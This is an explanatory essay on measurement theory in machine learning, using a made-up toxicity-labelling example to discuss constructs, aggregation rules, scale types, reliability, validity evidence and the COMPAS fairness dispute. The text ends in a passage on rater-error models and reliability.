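# Measurement theory in machine learning: constructs, measurement procedures and operationalisation

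## Constructs, measurement procedures and how to judge them

Measurement theory studies how people assign numbers or categories to things, and when they can treat those values as facts about an attribute of those things. Its oldest examples are length and weight. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists extended it to attributes that rulers and scales cannot measure, such as intelligence, social class and democracy. Developers of machine learning systems face the same difficulty, because many of the labels they use to train and test their systems stand for something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a comment is toxic, how much medical care a patient needs or how well a program reasons.

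A school mathematics exam illustrates the difference between a construct and a measurement procedure. The teacher wants to know the students' mathematical ability but sees only their marked papers. The ability is the *construct*, the attribute one wants to measure. The exam is the *measurement procedure*, which includes everything used to produce a mark: the questions, the time limit, the marking scheme and the person who applies it. If the procedure works, abler students tend to get higher marks. It can fail if, for example, long word problems favour fast readers. Halving the time limit may also change how the class is ranked, even though nobody's ability has changed.

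Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, define a construct as a postulated property or process that researchers assume shows up in the scores. Mathematical ability, for example, is postulated to exist and to be one thing rather than several, and that could be wrong even if every exam paper is marked perfectly.

### From the idea of toxicity to "toxic = 1"

Suppose that someone posts this under a news article about bus fares: "Did you even read the article, or do you just like typing?" The site wants to record whether the comment is toxic. (The comment is made up, and so are the five people who rate it below.)

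People mean different things by "toxic". In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked separate groups of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", with one word per group. Around six in ten of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults or demeaning language, and a third mentioned attacks on someone's identity. About a tenth mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, which nobody mentioned for "hateful". Together, all these meanings, including those that conflict, make up the *background concept*.

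The site has to choose among them. It might define a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a ...", the definition shown to raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels. Narrowing a broad concept to one explicit definition for a stated purpose is called *systematisation*. It settles some cases but makes others harder to judge. A polite comment that wanders off the subject is now probably not toxic. An insult that everyone in the thread laughs at becomes hard to label, because the rater must guess how other people will react. In the same study, raters also answered separate questions about identity attacks, insults and profanity, each with its own definition.

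To get labels from a definition, someone has to write guidelines, recruit raters (the people who assign the labels), give them a set of answers to choose from and decide how to combine their answers. Turning a definition into a working procedure in this way is called *operationalisation*. The 2022 study used four answers and assigned a number to each: very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) and not toxic (1).

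Five raters read the bus-fare comment. One answers "very toxic", two answer "toxic", one is unsure and one answers "not toxic". The site counts "very toxic" and "toxic" as votes for toxicity and goes with the majority. Three of the five raters voted for toxicity, so the database records toxic = 1.

That 1 depends as much on the *aggregation rule*, which combines the raters' answers, as on the comment. Here are the same five answers under six rules a sensible team might choose.

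| Rule for recording "toxic = 1" | Result for the five answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| More than half answer "toxic" or "very toxic" | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| At least four of five answer "toxic" or "very toxic" | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| More than half answer "very toxic" | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Anyone answers "very toxic" | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| The mean of the number codes is −1 or lower | −0.6 | 0 |
| The median of the number codes is −1 or lower | −1 | 1 |

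Real datasets involve the same kind of choice. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) use Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments with crowd ratings, and count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. About two thirds of the comments have four raters, so a two-two split counts as toxic, whereas under a rule of "more than half" it would count as non-toxic. The raters also saw each comment without the one it replied to, which is as much a part of the measurement procedure as the voting rule.

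In their main survey, Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five raters agreed on only 15% of the comments. For example, two raters found a tweet mocking somebody as a weirdo who makes memes all day very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not at all toxic. The tweet's median rating is "moderately toxic" and its maximum is "very toxic". A majority vote therefore classifies it as toxic if the threshold is "moderately toxic", but not if the threshold is "very toxic". Kumar and colleagues chose the median because a single outlier among the five ratings often determined the maximum.

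### Four levels and the steps between them

Political scientists have a standard description of how a loose idea becomes a recorded value. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the indicators (their word for any systematic scoring procedure) and the scores of particular cases. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted the scheme to AI and call the indicators "measurement instruments" and the scores "measurements".

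For the bus-fare comment, the background concept is everything people mean by "toxic", and the systematised concept is the definition about leaving a discussion. The guidelines, raters, answer scale and majority rule form the procedure, and the recorded 1 is the measurement. Systematisation turns the broad idea into the definition, and operationalisation turns the definition into the procedure. Applying the procedure to a comment produces the measurement. People can then examine whether the measurements mean what they should, and revise the procedure or the definition if they do not. Wallach and colleagues call this interrogation. For example, if raters keep disagreeing about sarcasm, the site may need to add a sentence on it to the guidelines or the definition.

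A one-sentence definition of a construct is usually not enough. Wallach and colleagues take the example of text that demeans social groups. They start from a general definition, about dehumanising or offensive associations, but it can still be read in too many ways. So they draw on research in linguistics and psychology for patterns that a reader can find in a text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They then define the quantity to measure as the total number of these patterns. All of this comes before anyone picks raters or writes guidelines for them.

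Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. A user who says that sarcasm is not toxic disputes the definition, while one who says that the raters should have seen the whole thread disputes the operationalisation. Adcock and Collier describe a case in which several prominent scholars did not notice that their operationalisation failed to match their definition. These scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy, but the political scientist Pamela Paxton pointed out that their indicators counted only male suffrage. A reader could therefore accept their definitions and still reject their scores. When Paxton built an indicator that included women's suffrage, the findings changed substantially.

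Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two test sets for stereotyping in language models. Both come with a high-level definition of a stereotype, and crowdworkers had to decide the rest, such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Different workers may have decided differently, which would make it unclear what the combined score measures. Language models make it easy to produce more explicit definitions. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, notes that a model can draft many plausible rubrics for one concept, each with the boundary in a slightly different place. Researchers still need theory and knowledge of the setting to choose the rubric that answers their research question.

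### The target variable

Most of these labels exist to train models. In supervised learning, a developer collects many pairs of an input X (the text of a comment) and a recorded answer Y (toxic = 1 or 0), called the *target variable*. A training algorithm then adjusts a function f until f(X) is close to Y across the pairs, and the developer hopes it will also be close on new comments. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes the standard setting as one where people specify Y independently of the learning process.

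Training therefore never compares Y with the construct. A model trained on labels like the one above learns to predict whether at least three of five such raters, given that definition, would choose one of the top two answers. More data improves this prediction, so if the raters regularly mistake bluntness for rudeness, a model trained on ten times as much data will reproduce that mistake more accurately.

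Sometimes developers have no ratings and instead use an available quantity, called a *proxy*, in place of the construct. For example, *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses US health care models that predict a patient's costs and treat the prediction as a measure of the care the patient needs. A trained model is itself a measurement procedure, since it takes an input, such as a comment, and assigns it a value. A procedure packaged for reuse, such as a toxicity classifier or a benchmark, is an *instrument*.

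### Representational and pragmatic measurement

A majority vote about rudeness may not be measurement in the same sense as a thermometer reading. In *Measuring Up* (2016), an essay for Oxford University Press, the statistician David Hand places measurements between two extremes. One is *representational* measurement, which starts from relations among objects that anyone can check before assigning numbers. For example, if one rock stretches a spring further than another, it gets a larger number for its weight. If two rocks together stretch the spring as far as a third, their numbers must add up to the third rock's number.

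*Pragmatic* measurement has no such relations to copy. Hand's example is inflation. Economists can define it in several ways, none of them the right one, and they choose according to the question they want to answer. Only the procedure fixes exactly what "inflation" means. Jacobs and Wallach use socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. A researcher who measured it by income alone would rank a wealthy artist who earns little far too low. Adding wealth, education and occupation gives a different measure, and how much weight each should get depends on the purpose.

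Most measurement mixes the two. Height seems clearly representational, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that someone must still decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. If each reading is the true height plus a random error centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But averaging does not remove the exaggeration in heights on dating sites, where men overstate theirs more often than women do, and by more.

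Toxicity is close to the pragmatic end because two comments cannot be compared physically, as two weights can by hanging them on a spring. Hoyle and colleagues describe the same problem in social psychology, where researchers typically cannot establish that two people hold the same attitude without relying on the numbers they are trying to justify.

### What arithmetic the numbers allow

The distinction affects what one may compute. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out four types of scale in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). They differ in how freely one can replace the numbers with other numbers without losing information.

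On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts or codes for "insult", "threat" and "profanity". Any one-to-one replacement is allowed, and the useful arithmetic is counting how many cases fall in each class and which class is largest. An *ordinal* scale adds order, as in the hardness of minerals. Any replacement that keeps the order is allowed, so medians and percentiles make sense, but strictly means do not. On an *interval* scale equal differences are equal amounts, and the allowed replacements have the form x′ = ax + b with a positive, as when Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. Means and standard deviations make sense, but ratios do not, because the zero is a convention. Hand quotes a newspaper that reported London temperatures of 55 °F (13 °C) as three times the February average. A third of 55 °F is below freezing and a third of 13 °C is above it, so the two scales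 imply different averages. A *ratio* scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say "three times as much". The only allowed replacements have the form x′ = ax, as when inches become feet.

Toxicity answers look ordinal at best. "Very toxic" is worse than "toxic", but nobody has shown that the step between them equals the step from "toxic" to "unsure", and it is debatable whether "unsure" is a degree of toxicity at all. The mean of −0.6 in the table above depends on treating these steps as equal. If the site coded "very toxic" as −5 instead of −2, the order of the answers would stay the same, but the mean would fall to −1.2 and the label based on it would change from 0 to 1. The median stays at −1 as long as "very toxic" has the lowest code. Stevens accepted means on ordinal data because they often led to fruitful results, but he asked for caution with the conclusions.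 Calculating the share of comments labelled 1 doesn't require equal steps, because it only involves counting.

### Reliability, validity and the evidence for validity

*Reliability* is how far repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on repetition over time. They cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave 6 points out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next. Teaching skill hardly moves that fast, so the fault probably lies in the procedure. (Psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, express reliability as a share of variance.)

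With labelled data, the repeated measurements more often come from different people. *Agreement* is the extent to which raters give the same case the same label. Researchers often summarise it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Individual raters can disagree a good deal even when their combined answer is fairly stable. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each comment, and its score was the share who found it at least moderately toxic. The score from the first two ratings was within 10% of the ten-person score for 37% of the comments. With five ratings this rose to 78%, and more raters added little, so they settled on five.

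*Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the measurements as measurements of the construct. A filter that flags any comment containing a word from a fixed list of swear words is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same comment the same answer every time. But its validity is poor, since it passes the bus-fare comment and flags a delighted "that's f—ing brilliant". Whether scores can be valid but unreliable depends partly on terminology. Adcock and Collier report that some methodologists reserve "validity" for freedom from systematic error, so that noisy scores can still be valid on average, while others refuse to call very noisy scores valid.

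Researchers have to judge the validity of toxicity labels from several kinds of indirect evidence, because no record exists of each comment's true toxicity. Many studies compare labels with a *gold label*, the label treated as correct, but this is usually an aggregate of raters' answers and so needs validating itself. Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had put in front of "validity", and recommended treating the various validation procedures as sources of evidence for one property. Jacobs and Wallach use the seven kinds of evidence below, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses several of them for language models that grade text. The toxicity examples are invented.

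| Kind of evidence | Question | Toxicity example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A moderator reads fifty comments with the label 1, and most of them do look toxic. |
| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Guidelines that list only swear words leave out polite contempt. |
| Convergent | Do the results match those of other, validated measures of the construct? | Crowd labels mostly match those of trained moderators. |
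| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measures of other constructs where they should? | Sad or critical comments do not get high toxicity scores just for being negative. |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the procedure did not use? | Users leave a thread more often after a comment with the label 1. |
| Hypothesis | Do the results bear out what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct? | The share of toxic comments falls after a forum hires moderators. |
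| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | A filter trained on the labels deletes posts in which victims quote abuse they received. |

Readers from machine learning are likely to confuse predictive evidence with test accuracy. A developer who reports 95% accuracy on held-out comments has shown that the model reproduces the target variable on comments it was not trained on. Predictive evidence concerns something outside the procedure, such as whether people really do leave. The distinction between predictive and hypothesis evidence is less sharp, and Jacobs and Wallach mention that some traditions merge them.

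Convergent evidence is easy to collect but can be overinterpreted, because two instruments can agree when they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest, so its scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that also counts arrests. That agreement would provide little information about crimes that lead to no arrest, or about arrests of innocent people. Adcock and Collier add that a very high correlation can count against a new measure if it was meant to capture something the old ones missed.

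No fixed amount of evidence makes a procedure valid once and for all. Philosophers of measurement disagree about what validity is, but the practical advice is much the same. Researchers should treat "these labels measure toxicity" as a claim that could turn out false, and look for evidence that would show it. Wallach and colleagues also insist that researchers re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A classifier that did well on news comments therefore needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for video game chat, where "I'm going to kill you" may refer to the next round of the game.

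## Why a toxicity label is a measurement, and what follows

Suppose a developer writes no definition of toxicity, pays five crowdworkers per comment to answer "Is this toxic?", yes or no, and keeps the majority answer. The developer is still measuring something. The database column is headed "toxic", and whoever uses it will read it as information about the comments, so there is a construct. The majority vote turns each comment into a 1 or a 0, so there is a measurement procedure. The developer has therefore operationalised toxicity, but has left each worker to decide what the word means.

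Every target variable involves some choice of this kind, but it matters more for some than others. It matters little for the closing value of the S&P 500, since hardly anyone disputes the published figure. Loan default is less clear-cut than it looks. One public dataset from the US Federal Reserve records a serious delinquency when someone is 90 days late on a single account, so a borrower who pays the mortgage on time but neglects a store card gets the same code as one who stops paying everything. The choice matters even more for crime, because the records contain arrests and convictions, which depend on where the police patrol and who can afford a good lawyer. Toxicity records consist entirely of people's judgements.

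### A perfect copy of a flawed label

In an invented example, a site has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic under its stated definition. Its labelling procedure marks comments as toxic if they contain swearing. It marks 80 of the toxic comments and misses the other 20, which are contemptuous but contain no swearing. It also marks 120 friendly comments that contain swear words.

| | Marked toxic | Not marked | Total |
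|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic under the definition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic under the definition | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A model trained on such labels learns to copy the procedure perfectly. Its accuracy on held-out comments is 100%, because the held-out labels come from the same procedure. It does much worse when judged against the definition. Only 80 of the 200 comments it flags are toxic, so its precision is 40%. It finds 80 of the 100 toxic comments, so its recall is 80%. It is right about 860 of the 1,000 comments, or 86%, which is less than the 90% the site would get by flagging nothing.

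The test would also mislead a developer who had a better model. A model that flagged exactly the 100 toxic comments would contradict the recorded labels on the 20 clean insults and the 120 friendly comments, so its test accuracy would be 86%. A developer who chose by test accuracy would reject it and keep the copy.

Whether more data helps depends on the kind of mistake. If raters clicked the wrong button on one comment in ten, regardless of the text, a model trained on enough comments would still learn how raters usually label each sort of comment, because the errors would have no pattern to learn. But if raters mistake swearing for toxicity, the error does follow a pattern in the text, so the model learns it, and more data makes the model reproduce it more consistently. Collecting more varied comments doesn't help either if raters label them by the same procedure.

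Both kinds of mistake in the table have names in educational testing, which Messick explains in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when an assessment leaves out part of the construct, as the swearing procedure leaves out contempt expressed without swearing. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores, as friendly swearing does here. Messick thought every assessment has some of both.

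People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant, though. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that a US council of mathematics teachers wanted students to have. Similarly, the 120 friendly comments are mistakes if a site's operators are worried about people leaving discussions, but the operators of a children's site who want no swearing might consider them correctly marked.

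### Equally accurate models that measure different things

Test accuracy does not determine what a model measures, even when the target variable is sound. Suppose the outputs of two toxicity models each differ from the recorded labels on 50 of 1,000 comments, so both models are 95% accurate. If their mistakes fall on different comments, the models differ from each other on 100. One might make most of its mistakes on sarcasm and the other on dialect. A site that replaced one model with the other would block different people's comments, with no change in measured accuracy.

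*What Do Learned Models Measure?* turns this worry into a condition called *measurement stability*. Take any two models, m₁ and m₂, that a training process could acceptably have produced, for example by retraining on a fresh sample. The measurement is stable if, for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c).

The sign ≈ allows any conversion that the scale allows, so a model that reports a temperature in Celsius agrees with one that reports the same temperature in Fahrenheit. In a robustness test, a researcher instead perturbs the input of a single model and checks whether its output changes.

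For evidence, the paper's author, Indrė Žliobaitė, trained two linear models to infer temperature from air-quality sensors. The models shared two humidity readings but otherwise used different sensors. On data from a later period, their errors were similar, their prediction intervals were about equally trustworthy, and added noise degraded them in much the same way. But the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, so the reading depended on the choice of model.

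This is a small demonstration, with two simple models, one dataset and sensors chosen to make the point. The paper also claims that when such models disagree, we cannot call one valid and the other invalid. That seems too strong for temperature, since the dataset includes the actual temperature and we can check which model comes closer on a cold day. The claim fits toxicity better, because there is no column of actual toxicity to check against. Agreement between models would also prove little by itself, since two models that both copy the swearing procedure agree on all 1,000 comments.

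### What connects a procedure to a construct

The argument so far has assumed that a label can be wrong about toxicity. To justify that assumption, we need to explain what makes a procedure measure one construct rather than another, or none at all.

The physicist Percy Bridgman thought there was no gap between a concept and its measurement. He worked at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Existing gauges broke down there and he had to devise new ones, so he had reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that he took this literally. He regarded length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light as two concepts. If the results matched wherever both methods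 worked, he saw that as only a practical reason to keep one name.

On this view, each voting rule that a site could apply to the bus-fare comment defines its own kind of toxicity. The comment is toxic-by-majority but not toxic-by-four-out-of-five, without contradiction. Likewise, the swearing procedure perfectly measures toxicity-by-swearing-procedure. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid and nobody can sensibly ask whether it works. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that concepts would multiply without end, whereas scientists want a few concepts that many laws connect.

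Bridgman later conceded that his sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", but his habit of specifying every detail is still worth copying. To measure a moving streetcar, he wanted to know whether to run and jump on from behind with the measuring stick or let the car pick him up in front, in case it mattered. A labelling team that records whether raters saw the whole thread takes the same care.

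Many psychologists wanted their concepts to mean more than the procedures used to measure them. Some researchers had equated an animal's hunger with the time since its last meal. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that someone interested in the body's need for food couldn't accept this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. They called this system of laws a *nomological network*.

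Their worked example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should be related to social class and career aims, so a researcher can fairly safely reject the ambition interpretation.

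A network for toxicity might contain the claims that readers leave after toxic comments, that the people addressed feel attacked, and that old friends can say things to each other that strangers cannot. The better the labels fit these claims, the more support they have as a measure of toxicity. The swearing procedure would probably fail to fit the third claim, because it would label friendly swearing between old friends as toxic.

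Raters have no special authority in such a network. Cronbach and Meehl describe researchers who check a test of compulsive rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots in a drawing test may be just as good a sample of the trait. A criterion can also lose its authority over time. People first trusted the thermometer because mercury rises when things feel hotter. But observers agreed well on its readings and found more regular laws with it, and now nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. Crowd judgements of toxicity might similarly be a starting point that a better procedure later corrects.

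The network approach depends on the quality of the network, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that in psychology many of the links are missing, which leaves the constructs vague. Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. If labels do not predict who leaves, the labels may be bad, the site may have miscounted departures, or toxicity may not drive people away.

Messick kept the network but held that validity is a property of what the scores mean and the actions people base on them, rather than of the test. Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) made this more practical. Kane asks researchers to write out the reasoning from a score to a conclusion or decision, then look for evidence on the weakest steps. He feared that they would otherwise collect whatever evidence was easiest to get, and he compares them to a pilot who has lost the radio and compass in a storm but reports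 that the plane is making excellent time because of a tail wind.

A site that deletes every comment with the label 1 is assuming roughly three things: that other raters like these five would mostly agree that the comment is toxic, that comments such raters find toxic drive readers away, and that deleting them does more good than harm. Statistics on agreement help only with the first assumption. The decision to delete also requires a value judgement about how many friendly comments the site is willing to lose for each insult it removes. With the labels in the table, it loses 120 friendly comments to remove 80 insults.

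The same labels look much better if the site sends marked comments to a moderator, who reads 200 comments instead of 1,000 and finds 80 of the 100 toxic ones. On Messick's and Kane's view, labels can be good enough for one use and not for the other. Both also count harm as evidence, but Messick separates harm caused by a flaw in the measurement, such as banning people for friendly swearing, from harm that follows from an accurate label. Whether it is too harsh to close someone's account over an accurately labelled insult is a question of policy.

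Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition: a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Their *Validity and Truth* defines a valid test as one for which the statement "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. Correlations may help people find out whether the statement is true, but they do not make it true. The causation can be indirect, and Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, quotes their remark that the attribute acts somewhere in a "long and complicated chain of events".

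The swearing procedure shows how the causal account differs from the network view. In the table, label and toxicity correlate at exactly 0.50, which Cronbach and Meehl could count as modest support. But suppose the procedure responds only to swear words. If someone rewrote a friendly comment as a contemptuous one and kept the swear words, the label would not change. Toxicity does not cause the label, so on the causal account the procedure does not measure toxicity at all.

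If toxicity is the author's hostility, a defender can reply that it causes the label through swearing, because hostile people swear more. This reply fails if toxicity is a comment's likely effect on readers, as in the site's definition, because that effect comes after the words and cannot have produced them. A developer who uses the causal account therefore has to decide where toxicity is located, which is easier to avoid with the other accounts. The causal account also makes it more important to study how a comment leads a rater to an answer than what the answers correlate with.

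Its weak point is the requirement that the attribute exists. People mean many different things by "toxic", so the word may cover several attributes that have little in common. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers the requirement too demanding for the abilities of language models. He also finds that Messick and Kane offer too little help in working out what a construct is, and prefers nomological networks for benchmarks. He reports Borsboom's objection that hardly any theoretical term in psychology has a network precise enough to single it out.

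Freiesleben also mentions a proposal to combine the accounts, which uses a network to spell out the construct, an argument to justify each use, and a causal reading where the evidence allows one. This is probably sensible for toxicity, because sites have to justify decisions now and nobody has shown that toxicity is a single attribute. However, the accounts don't fully agree on what counts as evidence, since a correlation of 0.50 is some evidence on one account and possibly none on another.

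### "Toxicity is just what raters mark"

Some developers would reject this discussion and say that toxicity is simply what raters mark. Psychologists once had the same argument about intelligence. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring began by observing that people differ a good deal in their test scores, that they can hardly change their scores by trying again, and that another test produces roughly the same differences. Such consistency makes it tempting to say that intelligence is whatever the tests test.

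The survey by Kumar and colleagues showed that toxicity raters are much less consistent, so "what raters mark" depends on which raters a site asks and how it combines their answers. Even if raters agreed perfectly, defining toxicity by their labels would mean that a site could never improve its guidelines, because new guidelines would produce labels for something else rather than better labels for the same thing. It would also mean that a user whose friendly comment was removed could not call the removal a mistake.

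A construct can consist entirely of people's reactions and still differ from the labels. Toxicity does depend on reactions in a way that temperature does not, and the site's own definition mentions people leaving, so the more careful objection that reactions are the only standard is partly right. But the definition refers to people in the discussion, whereas the raters are paid strangers who may see the comment on its own and have to guess how others would take it. Their answers are evidence about readers' reactions, and that evidence may be poor.

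The slogan is harmless when someone only wants to know how such raters would answer. A model that predicts their answers well is then enough, because there is no further construct to measure. The slogan becomes a problem when the site deletes comments based on the prediction, or publishes it as a "toxicity rate".

### Contested constructs and the fairness dispute

Others doubt that a toxicity label can be wrong. They argue that, because people disagree about what toxicity is, a comment has no true toxicity for a procedure to measure.

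Jacobs and Wallach call a construct *essentially contested* when people understand it in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. Some research traditions refuse to measure such a construct until everyone shares one understanding. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical because many constructs people want to measure are essentially contested. They instead ask researchers to state which understanding they are operationalising.

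Otherwise, the result is the kind of confusion that Cronbach and Meehl had already described. One psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another also includes repressed hostility. The same study may persuade the first that a test doesn't work and the second that it does, and each can be right about their own construct.

How many of the 1,000 comments are toxic depends on the definition, and another definition might give 60 or 220 instead of 100. Some comments will be borderline under any definition. But once the site has chosen one, its procedure can still give wrong labels by that definition, and 120 plainly friendly comments are not toxic just because a few others are borderline.

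Jacobs and Wallach's main example of a contested construct is fairness, and their best-known case is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. An investigation led by the journalist Julia Angwin found that COMPAS wrongly gave high-risk scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants, and wrongly gave low-risk scores to white defendants more often, which means it lacked *error-rate balance*. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that COMPAS was fair because Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend, a property called *predictive parity*.

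Both statements can be true at once, as these invented figures show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Scored high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share of high-risk defendants later rearrested | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a high-risk score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk score means the same thing in both groups, so the program has predictive parity. But people who stayed out of trouble were four times as likely to get a high-risk score if they belonged to group A. Several researchers have proved that a program like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. (A program that made no mistakes would be an exception.)

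Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, rather than rival formulas for the same idea. One side held that a score should mean the same for everyone, and the other that the burden of mistakes should fall equally. Choosing between these ideas means choosing between values. When experts argue in mathematical terms, the defendants affected can hardly take part. Jacobs and Wallach find the same pattern in the debate between group fairness and *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, where "similar" is itself contested. Their analysis does not settle which standard a court should adopt, and neither would a better proof or a larger dataset.

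Both standards also treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so a model can satisfy them even when the target variable is flawed. Suppose half of the 1,000 comments come from a football forum and half from a gardening forum, with 50 toxic comments in each. Of the 120 friendly comments that the procedure marks as toxic, 100 come from the football forum. A model that copies the procedure makes no mistakes by the recorded labels, so it satisfies both standards. By the site's definition, it wrongly flags 100 of 450 non-toxic football comments (22%) and 20 of 450 non-toxic gardening comments (4%). Someone who audits the model against the recorded labels will not find this difference.

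### The size of the mismatch

The figure of 120 friendly comments is made up, and conceptual argument cannot show whether a real procedure would mark 120 friendly comments as toxic or three. The argument establishes that a label can differ from the construct it is meant to measure, and that a test against the same labels will not detect the difference. If the real figure is three, a site can reasonably ignore the problem.

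Cronbach and Meehl already wanted researchers to state how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. They imagine a creativity test whose scores correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. The scores also correlate 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, which suggests that creativity accounts for at least 0.60² = 36% of the reliable variation. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of it. They call the lower figure tentative, because the test and the problem may share something besides creativity.

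A developer could not simply repeat this with toxicity and swearing, because toxic comments may well contain more swearing than others, which would make part of the correlation legitimate. Psychologists have not used the idea much either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have used networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

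## Statistical models of how labels arise

No statistical model can show from labels alone that they measure toxicity. What a model can do is estimate how much of the variation in the labels comes from the comments, how much from the raters and how much from passing circumstances. The simplest model describes a recorded answer as a true value plus an error:

Y = μ + ε

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a survey that asks the same person twice how much television they watched per day last week. The true value μ is 3 hours. The person reports 2 hours the first time and 4 the second, so the errors ε are −1 and +1.

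In that survey, the true value belongs to the person who answers. When people label comments, it belongs to the comment, and the rater is a source of error. The equation therefore needs subscripts:

Yₙⱼₜ = μₙ + εₙⱼₜ

Here Yₙⱼₜ is the answer that rater j gives to comment n on occasion t, μₙ is the comment's true toxicity, and εₙⱼₜ is the error in that answer. Chew and colleagues then split the error:

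εₙⱼₜ = βₙ + ρⱼ + σₙⱼₜ

The term βₙ is *instance difficulty*, the error that a comment tends to produce in any reader. The rater's stable tendency, ρⱼ, might come from strictness or a lack of expertise. The term σₙⱼₜ is situational noise, caused by things such as tiredness or distraction. (Here σ is an error, although it usually denotes a standard deviation.) Chew and colleagues give the example of a fact-checker without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, which is a stable tendency. The same person marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another, which is noise.

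μₙ and βₙ have only the subscript n because they depend on the comment, not the rater. If sarcasm makes every rater answer one point too low, the answers look exactly like accurate answers to a milder comment. Hiring more raters would not distinguish these two cases, so the site would need other information, such as what happened later in the thread.

The sum also needs adapting for yes-or-no answers, which can only be right or wrong. Chew and colleagues put the sum on a hidden scale that represents how strongly a rater tends towards the correct label, then convert it into the probability that the rater is right. With the usual logistic conversion, a value of 2 means the rater is right 88% of the time. A difficulty that lowers the value to 1 reduces this to 73%, and one that lowers it to 0 reduces it to 50%.

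### Reliability and the errors that raters share

In this framework, *reliability* is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed values. Suppose raters score toxicity on a numerical scale. If true toxicity has a variance of 1 across comments, and a single rater's error also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the true value, then the observed scores have a variance of 2 and the reliability of one rater is 0.5.

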